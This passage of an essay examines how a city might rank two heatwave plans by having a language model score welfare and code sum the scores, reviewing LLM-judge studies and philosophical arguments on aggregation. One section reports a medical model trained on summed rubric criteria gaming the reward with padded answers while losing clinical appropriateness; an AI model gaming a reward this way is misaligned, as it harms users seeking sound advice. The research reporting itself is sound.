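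The main weakness of these tests is that the 120 problems are not independent. They all concern the same seven fruits in the same year, and the best fruit appears in 63 of them, so a method that happens to rank it first gets more than half of the problems right without knowing anything else. The stock problems likewise depend on a single month. A later paper, *DecisionFlow* (2025), shows how erratic scores on the same problems can be. A small Llama model that was simply asked for an answer got 40% on fruit and 60% on stocks, while a small Qwen model got 58% and 32%. The Llama model's stock score was close to that of GPT-4 with DeLLMa, though it probably knew much less about stocks.

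It is also unclear how much the probabilities contributed. In a setting that used less compute, Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities for all values, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems out of 120. With Claude 3 it fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%. With GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the options in concrete scenarios, and little from knowing which scenarios are likely. The utilities have somewhat better support. When members of the team compared pairs of outcomes, they agreed with GPT-4's preferences 70.4% of the time and with each other 77.5%.

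*PlanU* (2025) describes a test on a different kind of task, in which a small model, Mistral-7B, had to rearrange blocks with moves that sometimes went wrong. DeLLMa beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on two-step tasks, but got much worse as the number of steps grew. The test is a little unfair to DeLLMa, which treats each task as one decision and never reacts to what has happened. That limitation would also matter for home care, where the city could change the plan after a month if it was not working. All the models in these tests are much weaker than the best ones of 2026, which may need less help.

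### Ratings, votes and generated programs

Barnett and colleagues wanted to find good combinations of policies against three harms of generative AI in the media, one of which is political manipulation. Members of the public had proposed measures, such as giving people more control over their social media feeds. A language model takes a short story in which the harm occurs and rewrites it as if some of these measures were in force. A model then rates both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, where 1 means "a small number of people" and 5 "the majority of people in society". Code computes the benefit of the measures as

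```
0.65 × (drop in severity) + 0.35 × (drop in magnitude)
```

It then puts everything on a common scale, subtracts the experts' cost score, and adds a score for how much the public wants the measures.

Because the formula adds, a one-point drop in severity earns 0.65 whether the harm affects a few people or most of the country. Multiplying would give more credit when the harm affects most of the country. The scale for the number of people affected is also very coarse for this purpose. In a large country, 50 people with home care and 2,000 visitors to a cooling centre would both be "a small number of people". Probability has even less influence. The program discards a combination if the story is not plausible enough, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and otherwise ignores how likely the harm is.

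Barnett and colleagues say they estimate perceived harm, not actual harm. On 18 stories, the model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at .79 for severity and .71 for magnitude. In a larger set of stories, individual people agreed very little with each other (reliability .07), so the human ratings are themselves a noisy target. The recommendations also depend heavily on the weights. When only harm counted, the program chose 11 measures on average, including some that experts considered impossible. With equal weights for harm, cost and public support, it chose one.

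Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to predict how much each member of a group would like a draft statement of the group's common position. The system combined these predictions using a fixed formula, such as the average, and put forward the draft that scored highest. People preferred these statements to those of a similar system without the ranking step. This is good evidence that the individual predictions were informative, but it does not show that they beat an overall judgement of which draft the group would like, because the system without the ranking step made no such judgement.

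The Habermas Machine predicts each participant's ranking of the drafts and combines the rankings with a voting rule. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) found that participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. Votes are a reasonable way to choose a text that a group can accept, but they don't measure how much each person would gain. If everyone in the heatwave example voted for the plan that helped them, the cooling centre would win by 2,000 votes to 50, although home care has twice the welfare total.

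Health economists have used nearly the whole formula for decades. A typical model follows a group of patients over months or years, estimates the share in each state of health, and multiplies the time spent in each state by a quality-of-life weight. In *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (2024), Reason and colleagues had GPT-4 write the code for two published models of cancer treatment, and most of the programs came close to the published results. But the team supplied the methods and the numbers in the prompt, and the language model only wrote the formula as code, which is the reverse of the city's division of labour.

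Squiggle AI, a tool from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has a language model both estimate the quantities and write the code that combines them. If a user asks how cost-effective a charity is, for example, the model writes a program in Squiggle, a language for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, and corrects the program if it fails to run. Anyone can inspect the program and change its assumptions. However, nothing requires the model to include how many individuals are affected or for how long, or to use the same formula for two plans that a user wants to compare.

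### One overall score or a sum of criteria?

The most direct experiments on adding up scores in code come from grading chatbot answers, so they measure answer quality rather than welfare. Graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer should meet. For a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with acidosis, the criteria might be that the answer uses the correct formula and recommends giving only part of the dose at first.

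*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to turn a rubric into a score. In *explicit aggregation*, a model checks each criterion separately, and code computes the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *implicit aggregation*, a form of holistic scoring, the model reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, for instance from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues used both kinds of score to train a small language model, rewarding it for answers that scored well. The single score gave the best results overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but potentially brittle. They had set the weights by hand, for example 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one.

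Whether the judge had any criteria seems to matter more. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In one comparison on it, a model trained on bare scores from 1 to 10 reached 23.9%, and a model trained on single scores with a rubric reached 35.9%. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that, without any such training, a rubric raised a mid-sized model's accuracy at judging answers from 75.6% to 82.3%. The gain was largest when several answers were about equally good, and there was almost none in mathematics. So even if the city prefers an overall score for each plan, it should probably give the model the full list of groups, periods and outcomes first.

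The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, compares training on a coded sum with training on a single overall score. After 200 training steps, the model trained on the sum scored 56.2 on HealthBench's hard cases, and the one trained on single scores scored 50.5. But the first model's answers had grown to about twice the length of the second's, and a standard adjustment for length reduced its score to 3.8 and the second model's to 31.9. On a second benchmark, the reversal was much milder. The first model led 68.3 to 64.1 before the adjustment and trailed 44.6 to 53.5 after it. The developers chose the single score. They suggest that the sum rises with every additional criterion an answer meets, while a single score stops rising at some point.

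A penalty for length also lowers the scores of good long answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead measures whether the answers got the important things right. It trained a small model on medical questions, using the same criteria each time but combining them in different ways. "Coverage" in the table below is the share of detailed criteria that the answers met, which is the kind of score the training rewards. "Appropriateness" comes from separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training.

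| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not get lost in a long text. Training had this effect because a reminder to drink enough water can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency and is much easier to produce.

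Answer length alone did not cause the loss, because a version with answers 42% shorter was hardly any better. Using one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, but the model still did worse than before training. The pattern also depends on the subject. In science, switching to a single score recovered little, and in creative writing, training on the sum improved the answers. A language model graded the answers on both measures, although the physicians had written the criteria for appropriateness.

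The problem with the medical sum, that easy points can make up for a missed emergency, only partly carries over to welfare. A welfare total is meant to let a gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. Its points also have a common unit, at least in principle, unlike points for urgency and for drinking water. And the damage in the medical case came from training, which reinforces whatever raises the score, whereas the city only wants to rank two plans that already exist. The city would have the same problem if consultants could revise the plans to raise their totals. They might add a leaflet for all 200,000 other residents, because a tiny scoring error multiplied by that many people could decide the ranking.

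Without training, the case for splitting a judgement is that small questions are easier to answer. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that an overall score needs a strong judge because the judge has to weigh many things at once. Gunjal and colleagues' results partly fit this, since rubrics helped the smallest judges most. If easier questions are the main advantage of splitting, that advantage should shrink as models improve.

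Whether splitting a judgement helps also depends on how it is split. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), models judged how well a reference text supported an answer. On the two question sets that required complete answers, every judge was less accurate when it checked the answer's claims one by one than when it gave an overall verdict, probably because this method never checks for claims the answer leaves out. When the judges instead checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference, they were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the overall verdict on one set and about equal on the other. Checking the answer's own claims worked well on questions about common misconceptions, where the problem is false claims rather than missing ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites evidence that splitting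 a judgement too finely can hide omissions.

The city could make the same mistake by taking its groups from the plans' own descriptions. A brochure for the cooling centre will mention the visitors but may leave out the people who live next to its noisy generators. It would be safer to start from a list of everyone in the area and ask how each plan would affect them.

The exact formula for combining separate verdicts may matter less than expected. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the verdicts fixed and changed only how code weighted and grouped them, and no variant was consistently better. This resembles Dawes's finding about equal weights, and the same caution applies because the importance ratings in that experiment only ran from 1 to 5, while the city's head counts and durations differ far more.

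None of these experiments compares an estimate with people's actual welfare. SafetyAnalyst's tests use safety labels, DeLLMa's use revenue and stock returns, and the rubric studies use the quality of answers. Bakker and colleagues came closest by asking the people concerned, but they asked only which statement those people preferred. To test the method on welfare, the city could survey residents during a heatwave, some with a plan in place and some without. It could then multiply the average difference between the two groups by the number of people and days, and see whether the coded total or the model's overall score was closer to the result. This test would still somewhat favour the coded total, because calculating the survey result as a sum also means assuming that welfare can be added up.

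## What does the explicit sum guarantee, and on what conditions?

The aggregation rule alone determines how the city's totals respond to a change in the inputs. The rule adds up p × n × d × w over all the cells, where p is probability, n is head count, d is the number of days, and w is the welfare score per person per day. The city would still need a survey to find out whether the totals are accurate.

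### Four short proofs

Every term for group g contains its head count, which therefore factors out:

```
contribution of g = n_g × Σ_o,t [ p(o|a) × d_t × w(g,t,o) ]
```

Nothing inside the brackets depends on the head count n_g, so multiplying n_g by k multiplies the group's contribution by k. Plan A has only one group, so its total is also multiplied by k. If 4,000 people used the cooling centre instead of 2,000, Plan A's total would be 4,000 × 10 × 1 × 0.9 = 36,000, the same as Plan B's.

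The length of a period factors out in the same way, so a 20-day heatwave would also give Plan A 36,000. This holds only if the score stays constant throughout the period. If people are more exhausted after ten days, and a day at the centre is then worth +2, the later days must be counted as a separate period. They would add 36,000, bringing the total to 54,000.

Let V(o) be the welfare total if outcome o happens. The outcome contributes p(o|a) × V(o), which is proportional to its probability. If the chance that carers visit drops from 0.8 to 0.4, Plan B's total also halves, to 18,000, because the other outcome is worth 0. Plan B then ties with Plan A. If a failed care scheme instead left the clients worse off, at −1 a day, Plan B's total would be 33,000 at a probability of 0.8 and only 9,000 at 0.4, because the bad outcome becomes more likely as the good one becomes less likely.

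Raising a single score by x adds p × n × d × x to the total. The probability p, head count n and duration d are never negative, so a higher score can never lower the total. Raising the score for home care from 3 to 3.5 adds 0.8 × 50 × 300 × 0.5 = 6,000.

People's overall judgements can violate this last property, even though it may seem too obvious to need a proof. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes an experiment in which 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial includes all the pain of the shorter one and more, so any sum of the pain ranks it as worse. Yet 69% chose to repeat the longer trial. People seem to make this mistake when they judge each experience by itself, since they almost always chose correctly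 when two such experiences were described side by side.

The proofs don't show that a total ought to be proportional to numbers, time and probability, which is a moral question.

### Conditions on the scores

The first condition is that the score w must not change when the count, duration or probability shown to the model changes. In the proofs, w is a fixed number, but in practice a model produces it from a description. If the score rose from +1 to +1.5 when the description mentioned 4,000 visitors instead of 2,000, doubling the head count would triple Plan A's total, from 18,000 to 54,000. Similarly, a model that reads that home care may never start could lower the score from 3 to 2, and the code would then discount for the same risk again.

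Language models react to numbers they should ignore. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), model judges marked answers from 0 to 5 after seeing a mark that an earlier judge had supposedly given. The mark was actually random, and the paper concludes that such marks compromise the judges' independence.

Head counts are a harder case because they can affect how much each person benefits. If 4,000 people squeeze into a centre built for 2,000, each benefits less, and the score should fall. The description should then mention the crowding but still leave out the number. The formula remains proportional to the head count at any given score, but the total rightly won't double here because the score is lower.

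The scores also need a fixed unit, so that one point stands for the same amount of welfare in every cell. If the city scored home care on a scale up to 100 and the centre on a scale up to 10, Plan B's total could be ten times too high. Converting the scores afterwards may not solve this. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the scale's numbers in a judge's instructions. Even after conversion to a common range, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on an ordinary five-point scale, and 5.7% by more than 20.

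A fixed unit also requires +4 to be twice as good as +2, not just better. Kahneman and colleagues prove a version of this for one person's experience over time. If ratings only put moments in order and identify a neutral state, their axioms imply that total welfare is a sum of transformed ratings but don't determine the transformation. Adding the ratings themselves requires that equal differences between ratings represent equal amounts of welfare.

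The scale also needs a defined zero. If the model scores every cell 4 points too high, Plan A's total becomes 98,000 and Plan B's 96,000, which reverses the ranking. Plan A gains more from the error because it covers 20,000 person-days and Plan B only 15,000. The total also stops being proportional to the chance of success. Halving the chance that the centre works, from 0.9 to 0.45, would lower Plan A's total only from 98,000 to 89,000, because each person-day now scores 4 points even if the centre makes no difference.

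This error would not change the ranking if both plans' tables covered the same people and days, because it would add the same amount to each total. For this reason, theorists often don't require a meaningful zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, ranking options by the sum of welfare requires only "unit comparability". This allows adding a different constant to each person's numbers, but any scaling factor must be the same for everyone. The constants cancel because the same people appear in every option. The city does need the right zero, because its tables omit people whom a plan does not affect, which amounts to scoring them at 0.

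Finally, the scale must not cut scores off. On a scale that stops at +10, someone who would gain 25 points a day gets a 10. Two people who gain 6 each then have a higher total, 12, although their real gain is less than half as large. Raising the true benefit from 10 to 25 also doesn't change the total. A wider scale helps, and so does scoring each day separately, because a score for a whole year of care is more likely to hit the limit.

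### Conditions on the code

The code must add up the contributions, not average them. The average score of the centre's visitors is +1 whether there are 2,000 of them or 4,000. An average can even fall when a plan helps more people. If another 2,000 visitors gained half a point each, the average would drop from 1 to 0.75, although nobody would be worse off. Averaging several scores for the same cell, such as the five raw scores for home care, is harmless because it does not involve the number of people.

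Head counts, durations and probabilities have to enter the formula as numbers. Suppose the program instead used three labels for head counts: 1 for fewer than 100 people, 2 for 100 to 10,000, and 3 for more than 10,000. Doubling the head count from 2,000 to 4,000 would then change nothing, while raising it from 10,000 to 10,001 would increase the contribution by half. SafetyAnalyst's three likelihood labels have the same problem.

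Labels can also reverse a ranking. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example based on an American military standard for rating hazards. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the small spill's severity is rated negligible and the large one's marginal or critical, so the weekly leak gets the higher risk rating. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

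The numbers attached to such labels are largely arbitrary. Krisper lists several ways of numbering the same five levels from "very low" to "very high", including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A medium and a low effect together outweigh a high one by 5 to 4 under the first numbering, but the high effect outweighs them by 8 to 6 under the second. The labels establish only an order, which does not determine what a sum should be.

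### Why rankings are not enough

A ranking also establishes only an order, but DeLLMa fits utilities to a model's rankings and uses them to choose. This can work because DeLLMa serves one decision-maker. If a utility u orders that person's options correctly by expected value, so does a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. The probabilities sum to 1, so

```
Σ p × (a × u + b) = a × (Σ p × u) + b
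```

Every option's expected utility changes in the same way, so the best option stays the best. The utility scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

When two people's utilities are added, the sum depends on the unit used for each person, and each unit is arbitrary. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, give Peter a utility of 5 for option X and 4 for option Y. Paul's utilities are 2 and 3, so the options tie at 7. Multiplying Peter's utilities by 100 only changes his unit, but X now wins by 502 to 403. Multiplying Paul's by 100 instead makes Y win by 304 to 205.

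Skyrms and Narens point out that time can supply a natural zero, because an experience that lasts no time has no value. Each person's unit is still arbitrary, so they multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. Y has the higher product, 12 to 10, and changing either person's unit cannot change that ranking. But the city could not use products, because a single resident who gains nothing would make the whole product zero, and Skyrms and Narens found no sensible way to combine people who gain with people who lose.

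DeLLMa fits its utilities with the Bradley–Terry method, which does produce a kind of unit. If one outcome's utility is 1 higher than another's, the formula predicts that the model will choose it about 73% of the time. The unit therefore measures how consistent the choices are, which can be very different from how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected text almost every time in both cases, so the two improvements would get about the same value.

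Whitfill and Slocum study how to train language models on human preferences. They prove that no training method that uses only people's choices between answers can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because such data do not show which improvements matter most. They suggest asking people how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 such answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, but the comparison favours the first model because it had learned to predict amounts of money. Money is also a flawed measure of welfare, because £5 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

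The choice of comparisons also matters. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparing the Bradley–Terry utilities of two items is meaningful only if a chain of comparisons links them. If the city had a model rank different days at the centre against each other, and different days of home care against each other, the scores in one list could not be compared with those in the other. The city would need to include comparisons between the two lists, and a day on which nothing changes as the zero point.

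Asking residents to choose for themselves is not enough either. Suppose each resident says once which plan they prefer, and 60% choose the centre. They might prefer it only slightly while the other 40% badly need home care, or the majority might have the stronger need, but the answers would be the same. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per person cannot reveal a population's average utility. The paper studies how many repeated comparisons are enough, using a Bradley–Terry model for each person. But such a model makes people comparable by assuming that two people who choose equally consistently have the same amount at stake.

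Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose a test for a shared unit of utility. There has to be some good, possibly an abstract one, such that t more units of it raise everyone's utility by exactly t, whatever else they have. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice, has to rank options by the sum of utilities. They don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel. Several units can also pass the test, and the sums may rank the options differently depending on which unit is used.

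The choice of unit could decide whether home care or the centre has the higher total in the heatwave case. Suppose a frail client would give up three hours of free time for a day of home care, and a visitor would give up one hour for a day at the centre, but each would pay £10 for their day. In hours, home care has the higher total, with 36,000 against 18,000 for the centre, as before. In pounds, the centre does, with £180,000 against £120,000.

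The city avoids the problem with rankings by having one model score everyone against the same anchors. The scores then have a common unit by stipulation, but the model may not apply it consistently. The city can partly test whether it does.

### Tests that need no correct answers

Nobody knows the true score for a day of home care, but the city can still check how the score responds when the input changes. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. The tester makes a controlled change to the input and checks whether the output stays the same or changes as predicted (*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, 2026). The method is easy to automate. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) tested three language models without any human-labelled data, using 36 rules for how the output should respond to a change in the input.

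Four tests cover most of the conditions above:

| Test | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the centre's 2,000 visitors | Plan A goes from 18,000 to 36,000 | No change: the code averages or uses labels. Another factor: the count affects the score |
| Halve the chance that carers visit, from 0.8 to 0.4 | Plan B goes from 36,000 to 18,000 | The "no carers" outcome does not score 0, the code uses labels, or the probability affects the score |
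| Split the 300 days of care into two periods of 150, with the same description | Two contributions of 18,000, with the total still 36,000 | The model scores whole periods instead of days, or the code ignores their length |
| Ask for the same score with and without the head count in the request | The same score | The model already allows for the number of people, and the code counts them again |

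The city should run the first three tests twice, once with the saved scores and once with new scores from the model. The first run checks only the code, so its results must be exact. The second checks the whole system, and its results will vary a little. If scores vary as much as the five raw scores for home care, two averages of five scores can easily differ by 0.8 through chance alone, which would change Plan B's total by 9,600. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take roughly 400 scores for each version of the request.

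*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* suggests a better design for the last test. Its judges saw either the answer alone, the answer with a note that it was a revision, or the answer with that note and a random earlier mark. The second version helps separate the effect of the number from that of the extra words. The city could likewise compare a request with no mention of other people, one that mentions "other residents", and one that gives a random head count.

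One cell is not enough for any of these tests, because even very capable systems fail occasionally. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. They compared its evaluations of 200,000 positions without pawns before and after rotating or mirroring the board, which doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A contradiction like this proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, but not which one.

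The same study suggests a way to test whether the model puts scores in the right order. GPT-3.5 sometimes granted a suspect bail only after the researchers had added another crime to the suspect's record. The city could add a clear benefit to a description, such as a carer who also brings lunch, and check that the score does not fall. A higher score never lowers the total, but this does not help if the model gives the better day the lower score.

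*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) instead tests language models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, such as which option has the highest expected utility. Such questions are less useful to the city because its code already does that calculation.

A system can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong. For example, a model might return +1 whenever a plan helps someone at all, and 0 otherwise. Its scores would rightly not depend on head counts, durations or probabilities, and they would never fall when a description improves. But Plan B's total would be 12,000 instead of 36,000, and the city would open the cooling centre. Some real models come close to this. In Marks and Vollberg's study, the curve fitted to GPT-4o mini's isolated ratings was so flat that winning sixty times as much money raised the rating by at most about 13%. A system can also pass the tests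 with wrong facts. If 20 of the 50 people on the care register have moved away, Plan B's total will still double when the city doubles the 50.

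## Does welfare add up across people, times and chances?

Even if every score, head count and probability were correct, the city's totals would rank the plans correctly only if the good a plan does is a sum. The formula assumes *separability*: the value of one cell does not depend on what is in the other cells. It counts a day of home care as 3 points for a client regardless of how well her neighbours are doing, how the rest of her life has gone, or how bad things would be if the carers never came. These are moral assumptions, and there are serious arguments against each.

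### Adding across people

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's pleasures and pains, but, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he gave no argument for adding. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed set of people and a set of lotteries, each of which gives probabilities to the possible outcomes. It has three premises:

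1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that each outcome can have a number, its utility, such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when the probability-weighted average of its utilities is higher.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen.

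It follows that, with a suitable choice of utilities, the overall value of a lottery is a sum:

```
V = Σ_i Σ_x p(x) × u_i(x)
```

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and u_i(x) is its utility for person i.

In outline, the proof first uses premise 3 to show that overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities, because two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, then by premises 1 and 2 the overall value of the toss is halfway between the values of the two lotteries, and so is each person's expected utility. Other odds give averages weighted by those odds. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities (plus a constant) behaves like this, and premise 3 makes the weights positive.

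The theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit, so Harsanyi's premises alone would allow one resident's welfare to count ten times as much as another's. Greaves accepts this criticism. To justify equal weights, the city needs a common unit and a further argument, such as an appeal to impartiality.

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a different objection, that the theorem's utilities come from rankings of gambles and may not measure welfare. Suppose a person's welfare can be 0, 25 or 100, but the utility that fits the ranking of gambles is its square root, so 0, 5 or 10. Adding utilities then makes the step from 0 to 25 count as much as the step from 25 to 100. The total is still a sum, but unlike a sum of welfare, it favours people who are badly off.

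Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities welfare would only disguise that one was maximizing their sum. Sen thought that people can judge the size of welfare gains by introspection, without considering gambles. Greaves sides with Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one particular scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose a scale and then ask whether overall good is a sum of individual well-being measured on it.

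But the choice of scale matters for the city, because its scores come from written anchors and not from gambles. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the scores only if they fit gambles too. A day at +3 should be exactly as good for a person as a one-in-three chance of a day at +9 and otherwise no change. The city could ask residents, or the model, whether it is.

Others reject the premises. Suppose a coin toss decides how two clients will fare. In one version they both do well or both do badly, and in the other, one does well and the other badly. Each client has an even chance of doing well in either version, so premise 3 implies that the two versions are equally good. Egalitarians, who think that inequality is bad in itself, prefer the version in which the clients fare the same.

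The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 1 in 1967. If there is one place left in the care scheme and two people need it equally, it seems fairer to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them. But if it is equally good for either person to get the place, expected utility theory implies that a coin toss is no better than picking one. A utilitarian can reply that the scores should already include any resentment about unfair treatment, but Diamond's objection is meant to hold even if nobody resents the choice.

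Prioritarians take a milder position. They also add, but they first transform each person's welfare so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarians, they don't care how a person compares with others, so their view keeps separability across people. The philosopher John Rawls had a more general complaint, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) summarizes as the charge that utilitarianism unjustifiably blurs the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a bad day for the sake of a better week, but if someone else gets the better week, the person who had the bad day isn't compensated.

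The city's table can't fit any of these views as it stands, because it records gains but not levels. It shows the same +3 for a client who goes from 1 to 4 as for one who goes from 6 to 9.

### When an action changes who exists

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. In that case, the city gets the same ranking of plans from total welfare as from average welfare, as long as it averages over all residents each time. The two rankings can differ if an action changes who exists.

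Suppose a city of 100,000 people, whose lifetime welfare averages 70 on some scale, considers a childcare subsidy. The subsidy would lead to 1,000 additional births of children with lifetime welfare of 50, and would affect nobody else. Total welfare would rise by 50,000, but the average would fall to about 69.8. On the average view, the subsidy would make things worse, although it would harm no one and the children would have good lives. The average view also strangely implies that if everyone had a life of terrible suffering, adding people who suffered slightly less would be an improvement.

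The total view avoids both results, but it implies that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

The total also depends on the neutral point, since someone who would not otherwise exist has no baseline level to compare with. If the neutral level were 60 instead of 0, the 1,000 births would lower the total by 10,000. *Better than nothing* (Brown, 2023) examines several definitions of a good, bad or neutral life, and finds problems with those based on how a life's value develops over time and with some popular alternatives. Averaging doesn't need a neutral point, which is a practical advantage but hardly a moral reason to use it.

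### Adding across time

Kahneman and colleagues derive a sum over one person's moments from three conditions on how good or bad each moment feels:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time to an experience does not change its total value.
- Making a moment better never makes the whole worse.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before and after it.

The third and last condition is separability across time. Together, the three conditions give the sum of transformed ratings mentioned earlier. If a fourth condition replaces the third, the ratings can be summed without being transformed. The fourth condition is that raising two experiences by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which is better. In both cases, only the total time spent at each level matters, not the order of the moments.

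The order of events matters. A strenuous walk in the afternoon is a worse experience after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues therefore add up feelings rather than events, so the walk after tennis gets a lower rating. Similarly, the city's score for day 200 of home care should describe someone who has already had 199 days of it. She may have come to take the visits for granted, or have become friends with her carer.

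They also limit the theory to cases where someone has already judged that experience is what matters. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a whole life depends on more than momentary welfare. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. He thinks most people would consider the improving life better, even if total momentary welfare is the same in both. He does not insist on this judgement, but points out that it is at least reasonable and that summing momentary welfare rules it out in advance.

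Velleman explains this by arguing that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. In another of his examples, a person spends ten troubled years in a marriage, then either divorces and remarries happily or works through the trouble and becomes happy with the same partner. Each day may be equally good in both lives, but the bad years were wasted in the first and were the foundation of the happiness in the second. He adds that nobody reading the first chapters of a biography thinks its subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

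*A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022) defends the sum by counting more than how a moment feels toward its value. The value also includes what the person's past adds to the moment and what the person expects, or could expect, of the future. A scientist who wins a Nobel Prize may be too surprised to enjoy it, but the moment is still better because of the years of work behind it. Likewise, a happy day in the repaired marriage can be worth more than an equally pleasant day in the second marriage.

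This keeps the addition but makes the scoring harder. A model given only "a frail resident, one day, with a carer" has no information about the resident's past, so it can only estimate how the day feels.

In *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, the same two philosophers try to explain away the preference for improving lives. They imagine two versions of Benjamin Button, the character who ages backwards. One gets 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of welfare over five stages of life, and the other gets the same amounts in reverse, so both lives add up to 52. At any point along the way, people naturally prefer the improving life because they want good things ahead of them and bad things behind them. But someone halfway through the declining life would be just as glad of a level future, so this preference is for a better future and not for an upward slope. This is a good reply to anyone who values the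 slope itself, but it is less effective against Velleman, who thinks the slope matters only because of the story behind it.

Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, proposes that welfare at the end of a life counts for more than welfare at other times. Code can easily include this as a weight on the final period. If the 300 days of home care were the last 300 days of life for ten of the 50 clients, and those days counted double, Plan B's total would rise from 36,000 to 43,200. A view that rejects the sum without giving a formula is harder to code. Beverley and Hurley (2025), in *How Group Lives Go Well*, a proposal for representing welfare in databases, require only that a life's welfare correlates positively with the sum of the welfare of its moments. This requirement is plausible, but it does not determine which of two lives is better.

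### Adding across chances

Multiplying by probabilities assumes that only the average matters, and not how spread out the possible results are. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person may also care about the spread. Her example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with these prospects:

| Result | Probability | Utility |
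|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.20 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 0.50 | 4 |
| Great success | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazing success | 0.01 | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the job. The same number also comes from adding up steps. The person gets at least 1 for certain, 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3, and a final 1 with probability 0.01. Buchak's rule applies a function r to each of these probabilities:

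```
1×r(1) + 3×r(0.8) + 2×r(0.3) + 1×r(0.01)
```

If r(p) = p, this is the expected utility again. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to benefits that are not guaranteed. The start-up is then worth 3.10, and the stable job is better.

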